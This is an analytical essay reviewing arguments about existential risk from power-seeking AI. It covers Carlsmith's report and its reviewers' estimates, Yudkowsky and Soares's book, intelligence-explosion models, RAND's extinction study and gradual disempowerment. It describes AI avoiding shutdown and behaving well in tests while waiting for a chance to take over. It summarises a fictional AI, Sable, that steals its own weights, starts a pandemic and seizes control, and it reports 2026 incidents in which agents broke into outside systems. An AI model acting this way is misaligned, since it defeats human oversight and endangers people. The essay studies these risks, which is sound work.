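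Thorstad also shows that the result is easy to reverse. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either that is true, and developers have an easy way to make AI safe, or a sophisticated agent would recognise that Dreamland amounts to shutdown. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, but it means that counting states is not a good guide to what agents want.

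Showing that an AI would avoid shutdown also does not establish that it would take over. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that superintelligent agents may favour keeping their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering humans could reduce those options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

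These objections weaken the theorems more than they weaken Carlsmith's argument, because he treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about what to expect by default. But they mean that his premise about the difficulty of alignment must rest on evidence about training rather than on a mathematical proof. Sienicki and Sienicki also treat power-seeking as conditional, because whether resources or continued operation would help a system depends on its objective and constraints.

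The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different problem, which is that the argument may use "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI could escape human control seems to require general intelligence, including the ability to reflect on one's own goals. The claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal seems to require only instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goals it has. If the senses differ, the two claims can't simply be joined in one argument.

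This objection is stronger against arguments that begin with superintelligence than against Carlsmith's, which specifies the abilities it needs and relies little on the word. Carlsmith also doubts that reflection would fix a bad goal. An AI programmed to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it gets smarter, even once it understands what humans mean by "good". But he allows that intelligence and good goals could tend to go together in practice, so the objection depends partly on how real systems turn out.

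### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked for outside reviews of the draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects the twelve whose writers agreed to publication, including two added in later years. The table shows Carlsmith's original percentages first, followed by those of the ten reviewers who answered most of the questions.

| Reviewer | Possible by 2070 | Strong incentives | Alignment much harder | $1 trillion of damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
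|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
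| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The other two were Nate Soares, at more than 77%, and an anonymous computer scientist, at less than 0.001%. The median of all twelve estimates is about 3%, but they vary so widely that it isn't very informative.

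Similar totals can also come from opposite views. The software engineer and Wallace both arrived at 2%. The engineer thought APS systems very likely but expected warnings and corrections to prevent large failures. Wallace thought such systems unlikely by 2070, partly because he suspected nobody could build them without first understanding how their goals work. But he considered great damage almost certain if the earlier premises held. New evidence that APS systems are close should therefore raise Wallace's total a lot and the engineer's hardly at all.

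Aschenbrenner expected correction to be fairly easy, because many competing AI systems, better cybersecurity and control over computing power would hold a misaligned system in check. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to train systems not to seek power. Kokotajlo replied to this kind of optimism that there are many ways we could fail to get useful warnings. Thorstad's overall probability is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, mostly because he is extremely confident on two steps, giving probabilities of 0.1% that alignment is much harder and 0.5% for disempowerment. His 2026 paper argues that the case for catastrophic power-seeking is unproven, which is a much weaker claim than saying such power-seeking is nearly impossible.

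### Does multiplying the steps mislead?

*Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021) objected to Carlsmith's method and inputs. Soares, who later wrote a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that figure "much too low". He reached his own estimate of 77% by multiplying three probabilities: 85% that APS systems become possible, 95% that alignment is the harder task, and 95% that catastrophe follows.

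Critics of multiplying probabilities across many steps warn of the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, so each extra step lowers the product, even if it only divides the same events more finely. At 80% per step, six steps give 26% and twelve give 7%.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities can also mislead when the steps depend on each other. Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is very hard, and that people would fail to correct dangerous systems in exactly the cases where it is. Each problem then has a 40% chance, and multiplying them gives a 16% chance of both, but the correct figure is 40% because they always occur together. Carlsmith's formula avoids this error in principle, because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But forecasters may not manage to imagine that situation properly. They would have to picture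 a future in which misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and then estimate how well governments would be coping.

The conclusion can come true even if one of the premises is false. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Soares would reverse the argument, because he thinks survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right.

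Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He admitted this was a weak check, because he was by then used to thinking in six steps. He also pointed out that a single overall guess has the opposite fault, because it can hide how many things must happen. The forecasting company Good Judgment later had 21 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, review the report, and the survey included a question about the multiple-stage fallacy.

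The fallacy is a good reason to distrust a low probability found by multiplying many moderate ones, such as Carlsmith's. It does little to explain Thorstad's total, which comes from two numbers close to zero. Sienicki and Sienicki object separately that using the same multiplication for every case obscures the differences between mechanisms such as misaligned agents, human misuse and reckless competition. Carlsmith's estimate covers only catastrophes that centre on misaligned power-seeking, so the total risk from AI could be higher even if all his figures are right.

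### Which premises the total depends on

The next table changes two of Carlsmith's figures and keeps the rest. The low and high values all come from reviewers.

| | Disempowerment 20% | Disempowerment 40% | Disempowerment 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment much harder: 15% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| Alignment much harder: 40% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 12% |
| Alignment much harder: 75% | 4.8% | 9.6% | 23% |

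Even the lowest total exceeds the 0.7% upper limit on the risk of natural extinction over a century, but the highest is more than twenty times the lowest. The two figures combined in each total probably rise and fall together, because a technical problem that is hard to solve in advance is also hard to solve in a crisis. That makes the 1.0% and 23% corners more plausible than the other two.

Developments through late 2026 have made APS systems by 2070 considerably more plausible. METR found that models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research, although Naam found that benchmarks overstate what models do inside companies. Wallace's estimate of 10% and Aschenbrenner's of 25% now look too low. Strong incentives to build APS systems also look more likely. In 2021 Carlsmith could still cite existing systems' lack of either planning or strategic awareness as a reason for doubt. Developers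 now routinely build and sell agents, which is hard to reconcile with Thorstad's estimate of a 20% chance of such incentives.

The evidence on alignment is more mixed. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems show that training doesn't reliably prevent unintended and harmful behaviour, which is evidence against the very low estimates. But breaking into a system to complete a task differs from seeking lasting power over people. The incidents are also the kind of early warning Carlsmith expected before any large failure, so their effect on the premise about a trillion dollars of damage depends on how developers and governments respond. They provide almost no evidence about whether humanity could recover from failures thousands of times larger.

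If the first two premises each rise to 95% and the others stay where Carlsmith put them in 2021, the total becomes 8.9%, about the same as Ord's figure for all other causes combined over a century. With Garfinkel's 15% for alignment being much harder, the total is 3.3%, and with Thorstad's 0.1% it is about 0.02%. Faster progress has made the early steps easier to accept, and most of the remaining disagreement is about alignment and recovery.

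## The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone by default

Carlsmith's total depends heavily on how hard alignment is and whether people could recover from a failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, are close to certain that alignment is very hard and that people couldn't recover. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, every person on Earth will die. Their claim isn't about today's systems, and they don't say when superintelligence will arrive. They think safe superintelligence is possible in principle but far beyond present science. *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the case that both men helped write for MIRI, puts the chance of extinction at over 90% unless governments intervene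 soon.

### From training to extinction

The argument starts with how developers make AI. Instead of writing a language model's behaviour line by line, engineers set up a structure containing billions of adjustable numbers, and an algorithm tunes those numbers on trillions of words. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) explains that nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and see what behaviour they will produce. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". Few people dispute this, but it shows only that developers can't check a system's goals by inspection, not that those goals are bad.

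The argument's next step is that training doesn't determine what a system will end up pursuing. Developers reward success at long tasks, which favours systems that keep working towards an end and find ways around obstacles. In that sense the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win. But many different aims can produce the same good behaviour during training, so a system may learn a stand-in that matches the intended goal only in familiar conditions, like the agent that ran to the coin's old location. MIRI separates choosing the right goal for an AI (outer alignment) from getting any chosen goal into it (inner alignment), and considers the second problem more fundamental. The main analogy is with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. The economist Hanson, reviewing the book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, adds that sex with contraception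 would have been very hard to predict from how natural selection works.

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would come into conflict with humanity and win. They expect conflict because more resources and control would help with almost any goal, and people use resources and might build a rival system. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans, which gives them about 200 years of thinking a week. MIRI concedes that technology wouldn't advance 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time, but expects such a mind to need fewer of them. The superintelligence wouldn't have to hate people to kill them, because its industry might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect.

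Some economists' reasoning suggests that even a far superior AI would gain by trading with people. MIRI replies that this stops being true when one side would gain more by taking over, and that people didn't keep trading with horses once they had cars.

The last step in the argument is that developers would get no second try if the first failure of an AI able to take over killed everyone. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. Developers can do this with an AI that is too weak to take over, but its behaviour may not show what a stronger one would do if it had a real chance of succeeding. A system waiting for that chance would have good reason to behave well in tests.

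### Argument, analogy and story

In *Resources for Introduction*, part of a long online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the book covers "the entire core argument". But much of its persuasive force comes from comparisons. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to building space probes, whose faults may appear only after launch; to building nuclear reactors, where a reaction can accelerate faster than operators can respond; and to computer security, where a defence must withstand an intelligent attacker. These comparisons explain why a problem with all three features would be very hard, but they don't show how strongly alignment has those features. Kraus points out that other comparisons make alignment look easier.

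Three chapters follow Sable, a fictional AI that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, improves itself and takes over the world. The story shows that these steps can fit together, but it isn't evidence that they are likely. Kraus reads it as a list of points where people could intervene, for example by securing the model's files or the biology laboratories. He also finds it implausible that a company would do no real safety testing on a system able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and that nobody would suspect AI of causing the plague. An AI also doesn't have to gain all of Sable's abilities at once, so people may see superhuman mathematics well before an AI can take over.

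### What the reviewers dispute

Kraus thinks the analogy with evolution leaves out the engineers, who can supervise an AI's development, pause it to run tests and change its direction when it goes wrong. Nobody did this for natural selection. He also thinks developers might use AI to help solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI capable of finding the solution would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Their reply is strong when only a superintelligence could test a proposal, but weaker when people can check the work, as with a monitoring tool that either finds a deliberately planted flaw or misses it.

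Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), takes the danger of superintelligence seriously but thinks the book defends it badly. She notes that Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2006 that AI would have alien values, when he expected programmers to write it by hand. She argues that if a superintelligence's values would change unrecognisably as it improved itself, it hardly matters whether earlier versions were trained or written by hand. She adds that today's models learn from human writing, and that their failures have had quite familiar motives, as when chatbots flatter users to keep them engaged. Collier agrees that present safety techniques may not work on much stronger systems, but faults the book for using current failures as evidence while ignoring the fixes.

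Collier's main objection is that "one shot" makes sense only if AI jumps from safe to overwhelming, and that the book barely defends such a jump. If progress is continuous, she says, developers can learn from each generation. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. The forum essay *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes both her emphasis on the intelligence explosion and her inference that gradual progress gives more than one try. Replying as Clara, Collier conceded that she had described the required explosion in too extreme a form, but she still held that the book's scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and earlier systems.

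Both sides are partly right. Even if progress is gradual, some system will be the first that could succeed in taking over, so developers can't avoid a first real test. But they would know more when they reached it, because the last safe system would closely resemble the first dangerous one. They would also have other, similarly capable AI systems to monitor it. These advantages would be much smaller if systems were already hiding their aims, or if all the monitoring systems had the same fault. So gradual progress undermines the claim that failure is almost certain, but it doesn't show that success is likely.

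Will MacAskill also criticised the book's confidence. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nobody can be more than 90% sure that everything needed for a safe outcome will happen, so racing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% risk of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book doesn't argue for a 10% risk and that he hadn't criticised that claim. A 10% risk would be more than enough to make AI a material addition to the planet's risk, but it is far below the near-certainty implied by "everyone dies".

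### How Gowers changed his mind about wants

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, came to the book as a sceptic who had worried much more about climate change than AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he describes the debate as a series of layers. The first is the objections that immediately come to mind, the next is the standard answers to them, and so on. He says that until recently his own objections all belonged to the first layer. He raised them with Yudkowsky in a three-hour conversation recorded in January 2025. The recording was never published, and Gowers thinks this was probably because his objections didn't interest Yudkowsky.

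Gowers began to look more closely at the issue after another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, gave up research to work on AI safety and asked him to advise a new institute. Gowers read the book within a day and found it better than he had expected. He remains too uncertain to urge any particular estimate on his readers.

His main objection in 2025 was that an AI can't want to kill everyone unless it has wants. The philosopher Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, still takes this line and answers his own question with "nothing much". Gowers now thinks the objection fails once the word is properly defined. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* (2026), quotes his definition, which leaves out felt urges and counts only "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". Cheung writes Gowers's breakdown of the risk as:

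P(doom) = P(A | K, W) × P(K | W) × P(W)

W means that AI has wants at all, K that those wants include human deaths, and A that AI has the power to cause those deaths. Gowers puts P(W) at "basically 100%". He cites the agents that attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, whose behaviour is hard to describe without mentioning what they were trying to achieve.

Stockfish also has wants under this definition and threatens nobody, so almost all the disagreement is about K and A. K has to include any aim whose pursuit would kill people, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be indifferent to people rather than hate them. Even if P(W) is 100%, the product can exceed 90% only if both other factors do. Someone who gives each of them 30% gets 9%.

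### Would AI improve itself explosively?

The time between harmless and dangerous systems could be short if there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and capability grows very fast. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued this by imagining an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need to make. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the idea at length in 2008.

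Good's argument shows why machines might keep improving, but not why they should improve faster and faster. Each new design could take longer than the last. A simple model separates the two cases:

dA/dt = c × A^r

Here A is the capability of the AI doing the research, c is a constant, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Better AI does more research, which raises r, but further improvements get harder to find, which lowers it. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

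| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 23 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3 years 4 months |

Growth continues but slows if the value is below 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. At 1.5, the formula reaches infinity after about 41 months, so in reality some limit would have to stop growth before then. The model doesn't show whether that limit is just above human ability or far beyond it.

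It also assumes that AI does all the research. If AI does a share s of the work k times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Even infinitely fast AI would only double the pace of research if it did half the work. It would raise the pace tenfold if it did 90%, and a hundredfold if it did 99%. So AI could take over most research tasks with only a moderate effect on progress, and then speed it up sharply as it takes over the last human tasks.

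Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), gives several reasons to expect the feedback to be weak. Good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A single slow part of the process can hold back the rest, and chips face physical limits. Huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess.

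These are good reasons not to assume that r is above 1, but they don't show that it is below 1. Companies can copy AI researchers far faster than universities can train human ones, and a rapidly growing workforce might keep up with harder problems. Thorstad also disputes a sustained explosion that leaves humans far behind, while Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires AI to improve only until it can defeat humanity. A short burst of improvement might be enough for that.

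### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of a project, and finally runs whole research cycles. One professor predicted that humans would become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them "by all means". Researchers disagreed about how soon this might happen, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

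These numbers don't represent AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed. They found some through searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion" and others through personal connections, which probably favoured people who already took the idea seriously. The split between company and university researchers is also hard to interpret. Those at companies may know more about unreleased systems, but they also have more reason to believe in their own products.

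The interviews are more informative about secrecy. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view on what companies would do with models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason for keeping them internal was to avoid helping competitors. Companies also have limited computing power, and running a model for customers leaves less for research. If companies do keep these models internal, outsiders could miss the gradual warnings that Collier and Kraus are counting on, even if progress inside the companies is smooth.

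### Klainerman's objection and the evidence of 2026

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) argues that nobody has shown the kind of self-improvement that an intelligence explosion requires. He accepts that AI can improve parts of itself. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, but within a learning system that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, some of which make it better at rewriting. AlphaEvolve has proposed changes to algorithms used in training its own language model. Klainerman says that in each case people direct the improvement of particular components, which is very different from a self-sustaining process.

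He compares this with attempts to create life in the laboratory. Chemists have made many of a cell's components, but after seventy years they still can't get the parts to work together as a living cell, partly because reactions that work alone can fail when other compounds are present. An AI that kept improving without human help would likewise need all the parts of the process to support one another.

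The comparison is useful but probably too pessimistic. A cell does nothing until enough of its parts work at once, but people already carry out AI research, so companies can automate one task at a time and keep people wherever the machines fail. Progress can also accelerate without being fully autonomous. If ten people directing thousands of agents could do a decade's research in a year, society would have little time to react, even though the process would stop without those ten people.

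Recent measurements show that AI is becoming much more useful in research, but they aren't enough to estimate r. Neither METR's results nor Naam's figures from inside companies show whether the extra research produces larger improvements each time or merely makes up for harder problems. To estimate r, researchers would need to know how much effort each successive improvement takes, and to separate the effect of better AI from that of more chips and money.

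Klainerman has a more basic doubt about whether AI can invent new ideas. Current systems get better at objectives that people give them, and he asks what objective could have led a machine to calculus or the theory of evolution, or from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He expects people to make the major advances in AI for the foreseeable future.

The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against this view. In September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and Klainerman reports that as many as 10,000 agents worked on it. In October the company released hundreds more manuscripts, including work on the Riemann hypothesis. AI can clearly go beyond what people already know, on problems that generations of experts could not solve. Klainerman replies that a proof can come from a new concept, a powerful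 extension of old methods or sheer computation, and that only the first would show the creativity he has in mind. The distinction is fair, but most human research falls far short of that standard.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a formal proof step by step. Some AI research is similarly easy to check, such as making a program run faster. Other parts require expensive training runs, and it may take weeks to find out whether an idea worked. But an intelligence explosion might not need a breakthrough like general relativity. AI could speed up its own development if faster code, better training data and many small changes to existing methods are enough to keep r above 1.

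## Could lost control become permanent? Extinction studies and gradual disempowerment

Losing control of AI would be an existential catastrophe only if people never recovered. A disaster might leave nobody to rebuild, or too little to rebuild with. People might also lose control without a disaster, by handing decisions to machines until they can no longer take them back.

### From a first failure to a permanent loss

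Sienicki and Sienicki describe the disaster route as a chain. An AI system fails, or someone misuses it, with serious real-world effects. The effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, and the damage grows until it threatens civilisation. Then survival or recovery fails. Each link needs its own evidence, which is much easier to find for the early links. Researchers have modelled how failures cascade through connected networks, but those models don't show that a society could never rebuild.

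Failures could plausibly spread through modern infrastructure because its systems depend on each other. Communications need electricity, and logistics, finance and emergency services need communications. A cascade is harder to contain when it disrupts the response. If the phones are down, repair crews can't coordinate, so the phones stay down longer. Backups that look independent may fail together because they rely on the same network. A country could keep all its engineers and equipment and still be unable to get them where they are needed.

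The obvious safeguard is to switch the AI off. Researchers are working on kill switches for rogue agents, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), though AI companies are under pressure from shareholders. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that shutdown can work well for a model on known machines. It works less well when copies run in several organisations or countries, when essential services can't function without the system, or when nobody notices the danger until people have acted on its outputs. Shutdown then prevents further harm but doesn't undo the harm already done.

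These problems could prolong a disaster without making it permanent. A society that has failed to recover after fifty years might still recover in the next fifty. The loss is permanent only if something prevents recovery forever, such as everyone's death or a power that can defeat every attempt to rebuild.

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total risk according to whether a catastrophe comes first:

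P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is any of the three forms of existential catastrophe, and C is a civilisation-scale disaster involving AI. Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes after C. The last term covers permanent outcomes that happen without C. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, so the numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| | P(C) | Q | Permanent loss after a catastrophe | Permanent loss without one | Total |
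|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 90% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Half the chance of catastrophe | 5% | 90% | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Half the chance of failed recovery | 10% | 95% | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| No gradual route | 10% | 90% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

With these numbers, preventing half the catastrophes lowers the total risk as much as halving the chance that recovery fails. Neither reduces the risk of permanent loss without a catastrophe, which makes up two-thirds of the original total.

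Q can also mislead on its own. Suppose the 10% chance of catastrophe consists of 9 percentage points of recoverable disasters and 1 point of permanent ones. If a safeguard cuts these to 3 points and 0.8 points, everyone is safer, but Q falls from 90% to 79% because the safeguard prevents a larger share of the recoverable disasters than of the permanent ones.

### Could AI kill everyone?

Extinction is permanent, so the dispute is about whether AI could cause it. RAND, a research organisation with a long history of work on nuclear strategy, examined this in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for anyone to describe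 a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They asked whether AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would try.

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.

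The team found a pandemic harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. An AI would therefore also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team couldn't show that a pandemic was a likely route to extinction, but couldn't rule it out.

The third possibility was deliberate heating of the planet. Much stronger greenhouse gases could in principle leave nowhere habitable, whereas people could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles. RAND's researchers called this deliberate heating "a true extinction threat", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, but found AI's potential role unclear.

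To cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim at it, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and keep running without human maintainers. The last requirement is a serious obstacle at present. As people died, the infrastructure that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down, and the AI would still have to find the survivors. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be "very hard" to bring about, but he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. This conclusion is much weaker than the team's starting hypothesis.

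Counting only immediate survivors may also make humanity look safer than it is. The Sociable reports that RAND's researchers noted that an attacker could combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

In *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. Once an AI was in charge, it could cause extinction by any means and at any speed. A commenter replied that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrower question.

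The Dutch example shows that a country can surrender after few deaths, but the occupation ended five years later with the help of foreign armies. A world that had surrendered to AI would have no outside armies to help it. An AI in secure control would also have time to replace its human maintainers, which would remove one of the main obstacles RAND identified. The objection is therefore a good one if AI can take and hold control of the whole world, but RAND's study wasn't designed to test whether it can.

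RAND's researchers also concluded that none of their extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which nobody intends to kill humanity. The paper sorts events in which AI contributes to the deaths of all or almost all humans into five categories. In one, nobody intends the killing. In the others, the intention lies with a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. Every such event fits at least one category. The list is useful for finding gaps in a safety plan, since controls on rogue AI alone might do nothing about the other four categories, but it doesn't show how likely any of them is.

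Their unintentional scenario starts with ordinary business activity. Robots become cheap, take over most work, gain legal rights in many places and eventually outnumber human voters. Covering farmland with solar panels and other machinery becomes more profitable than growing food. Food supplies shrink, protests fail, and most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

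This scenario lies outside RAND's three pathways because the harm comes from economic competition and doesn't require an AI to hide a plan. But for everyone to die, it would have to happen everywhere. If a few thousand people kept farming on a remote island, the species might survive, though it could still have permanently lost control of its future.

### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence without a machine seizing power or a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought to function. Kulveit and colleagues think we tend to overlook how much this dependence protects us, because we have never seen a world without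 it.

In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. People buy coffee mainly with money they earn from work, and their spending gives shops a reason to sell it. If AI did nearly every job better and more cheaply, most people would no longer earn an income from work, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs, but AI might leave few jobs to move to.

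Competition would make this hard to resist. A company that insisted on human approval for every important decision could lose business to faster rivals. Workers and employers would also stop investing in skills they expected machines to replace, which would make people less useful even before the machines were ready.

Governments could change in a similar way. A state that raised most of its money from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted, and AI could help it influence their opinions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique, concedes a related point about culture. Until now, cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. If human labour became obsolete, that need would disappear, and ideas that harmed the people who held them could spread more easily.

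Each of these changes could make the others worse. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profited from AI would have more money to spend on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they won favourable rules, they would become richer still. Making each AI system do what its developer intends wouldn't solve the problem, because the developers would still face the same competition.

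Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. As a hypothetical example, if people's income grew by 2% a year while the economy grew by 10%, after thirty years they would be about 80% richer, but their share of income would be only about a tenth of what it was. They might not see much wrong. If machines then outbid them for land and energy, necessities could become unaffordable even in a booming economy.

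A tenth of the world's income would still buy a lot of influence. Relative disempowerment is therefore existential only if it continues until people have almost no say and can't regain it.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a gradual route to disaster, which she calls accumulative risk. Smaller harms, including disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs, weaken a society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. For example, a banking crisis that a healthy country could absorb might bring down one whose citizens no longer trusted the government or the news. She distinguishes this from decisive risk, which comes from an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Many researchers treat the smaller harms as social problems separate from existential risk, but Kasirzadeh's hypothesis connects them.

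In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, accumulated damage makes a catastrophe more likely and also lowers Q, because it leaves a society less able to recover. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario belongs mostly in the final term, since it may involve no catastrophe. Weakened resilience explains well how a modest shock could cause a collapse, but it explains less fully why survivors could never rebuild, especially if the collapse also destroyed the AI systems that had done the damage.

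### Could people take their power back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both gradual accounts leave out resistance. In these accounts, feedback loops only make matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and change how they use them. People also respond to what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation that AI will take people's power could provoke a backlash long before that happens.

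Much history supports Jedlička. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all developed standards and regulators, and that this is a substantial reason for caution about predictions of catastrophe. A smooth, unopposed slide does seem unlikely. But Jedlička doesn't promise a safe outcome, since he thinks the spread of AI could bring major social conflict. Resistance is more likely to work if it comes early, while companies and governments still need people.

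That matters for the objection that people will keep their votes. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a forum essay, replies that strikes, votes and rebellions have force because the system needs people to do the work. This is too simple, because politicians still compete for the votes of retired people, who do no paid work. But retired people live in societies where other humans do the work, enforce the law and expect to grow old themselves, so we can learn little from their position about a world where almost nobody's labour mattered.

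People would also keep their property. They could live on income from land, shares and pensions, and governments could tax AI companies and distribute the money. This might prevent poverty for a long time. But many people own very little, and property is only as secure as the state that protects it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have seized property and revoked rights, sometimes within a few years. Those states still relied on human workers, so people had some influence and the state could not neglect their basic needs forever. A state run largely by machines might be able to neglect those needs indefinitely.

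Another critic, in a forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, finds it more convincing that AI would concentrate power in the hands of a few people. The critic expects developers to be able to prevent their systems from lying egregiously, which would make it easier for people to see what was happening and correct it, but concedes that the feedback loops would make this advantage difficult to regain if people ever lost it. If a small group ruled through obedient machines, most people would have lost their power to other humans rather than to uncontrolled AI.

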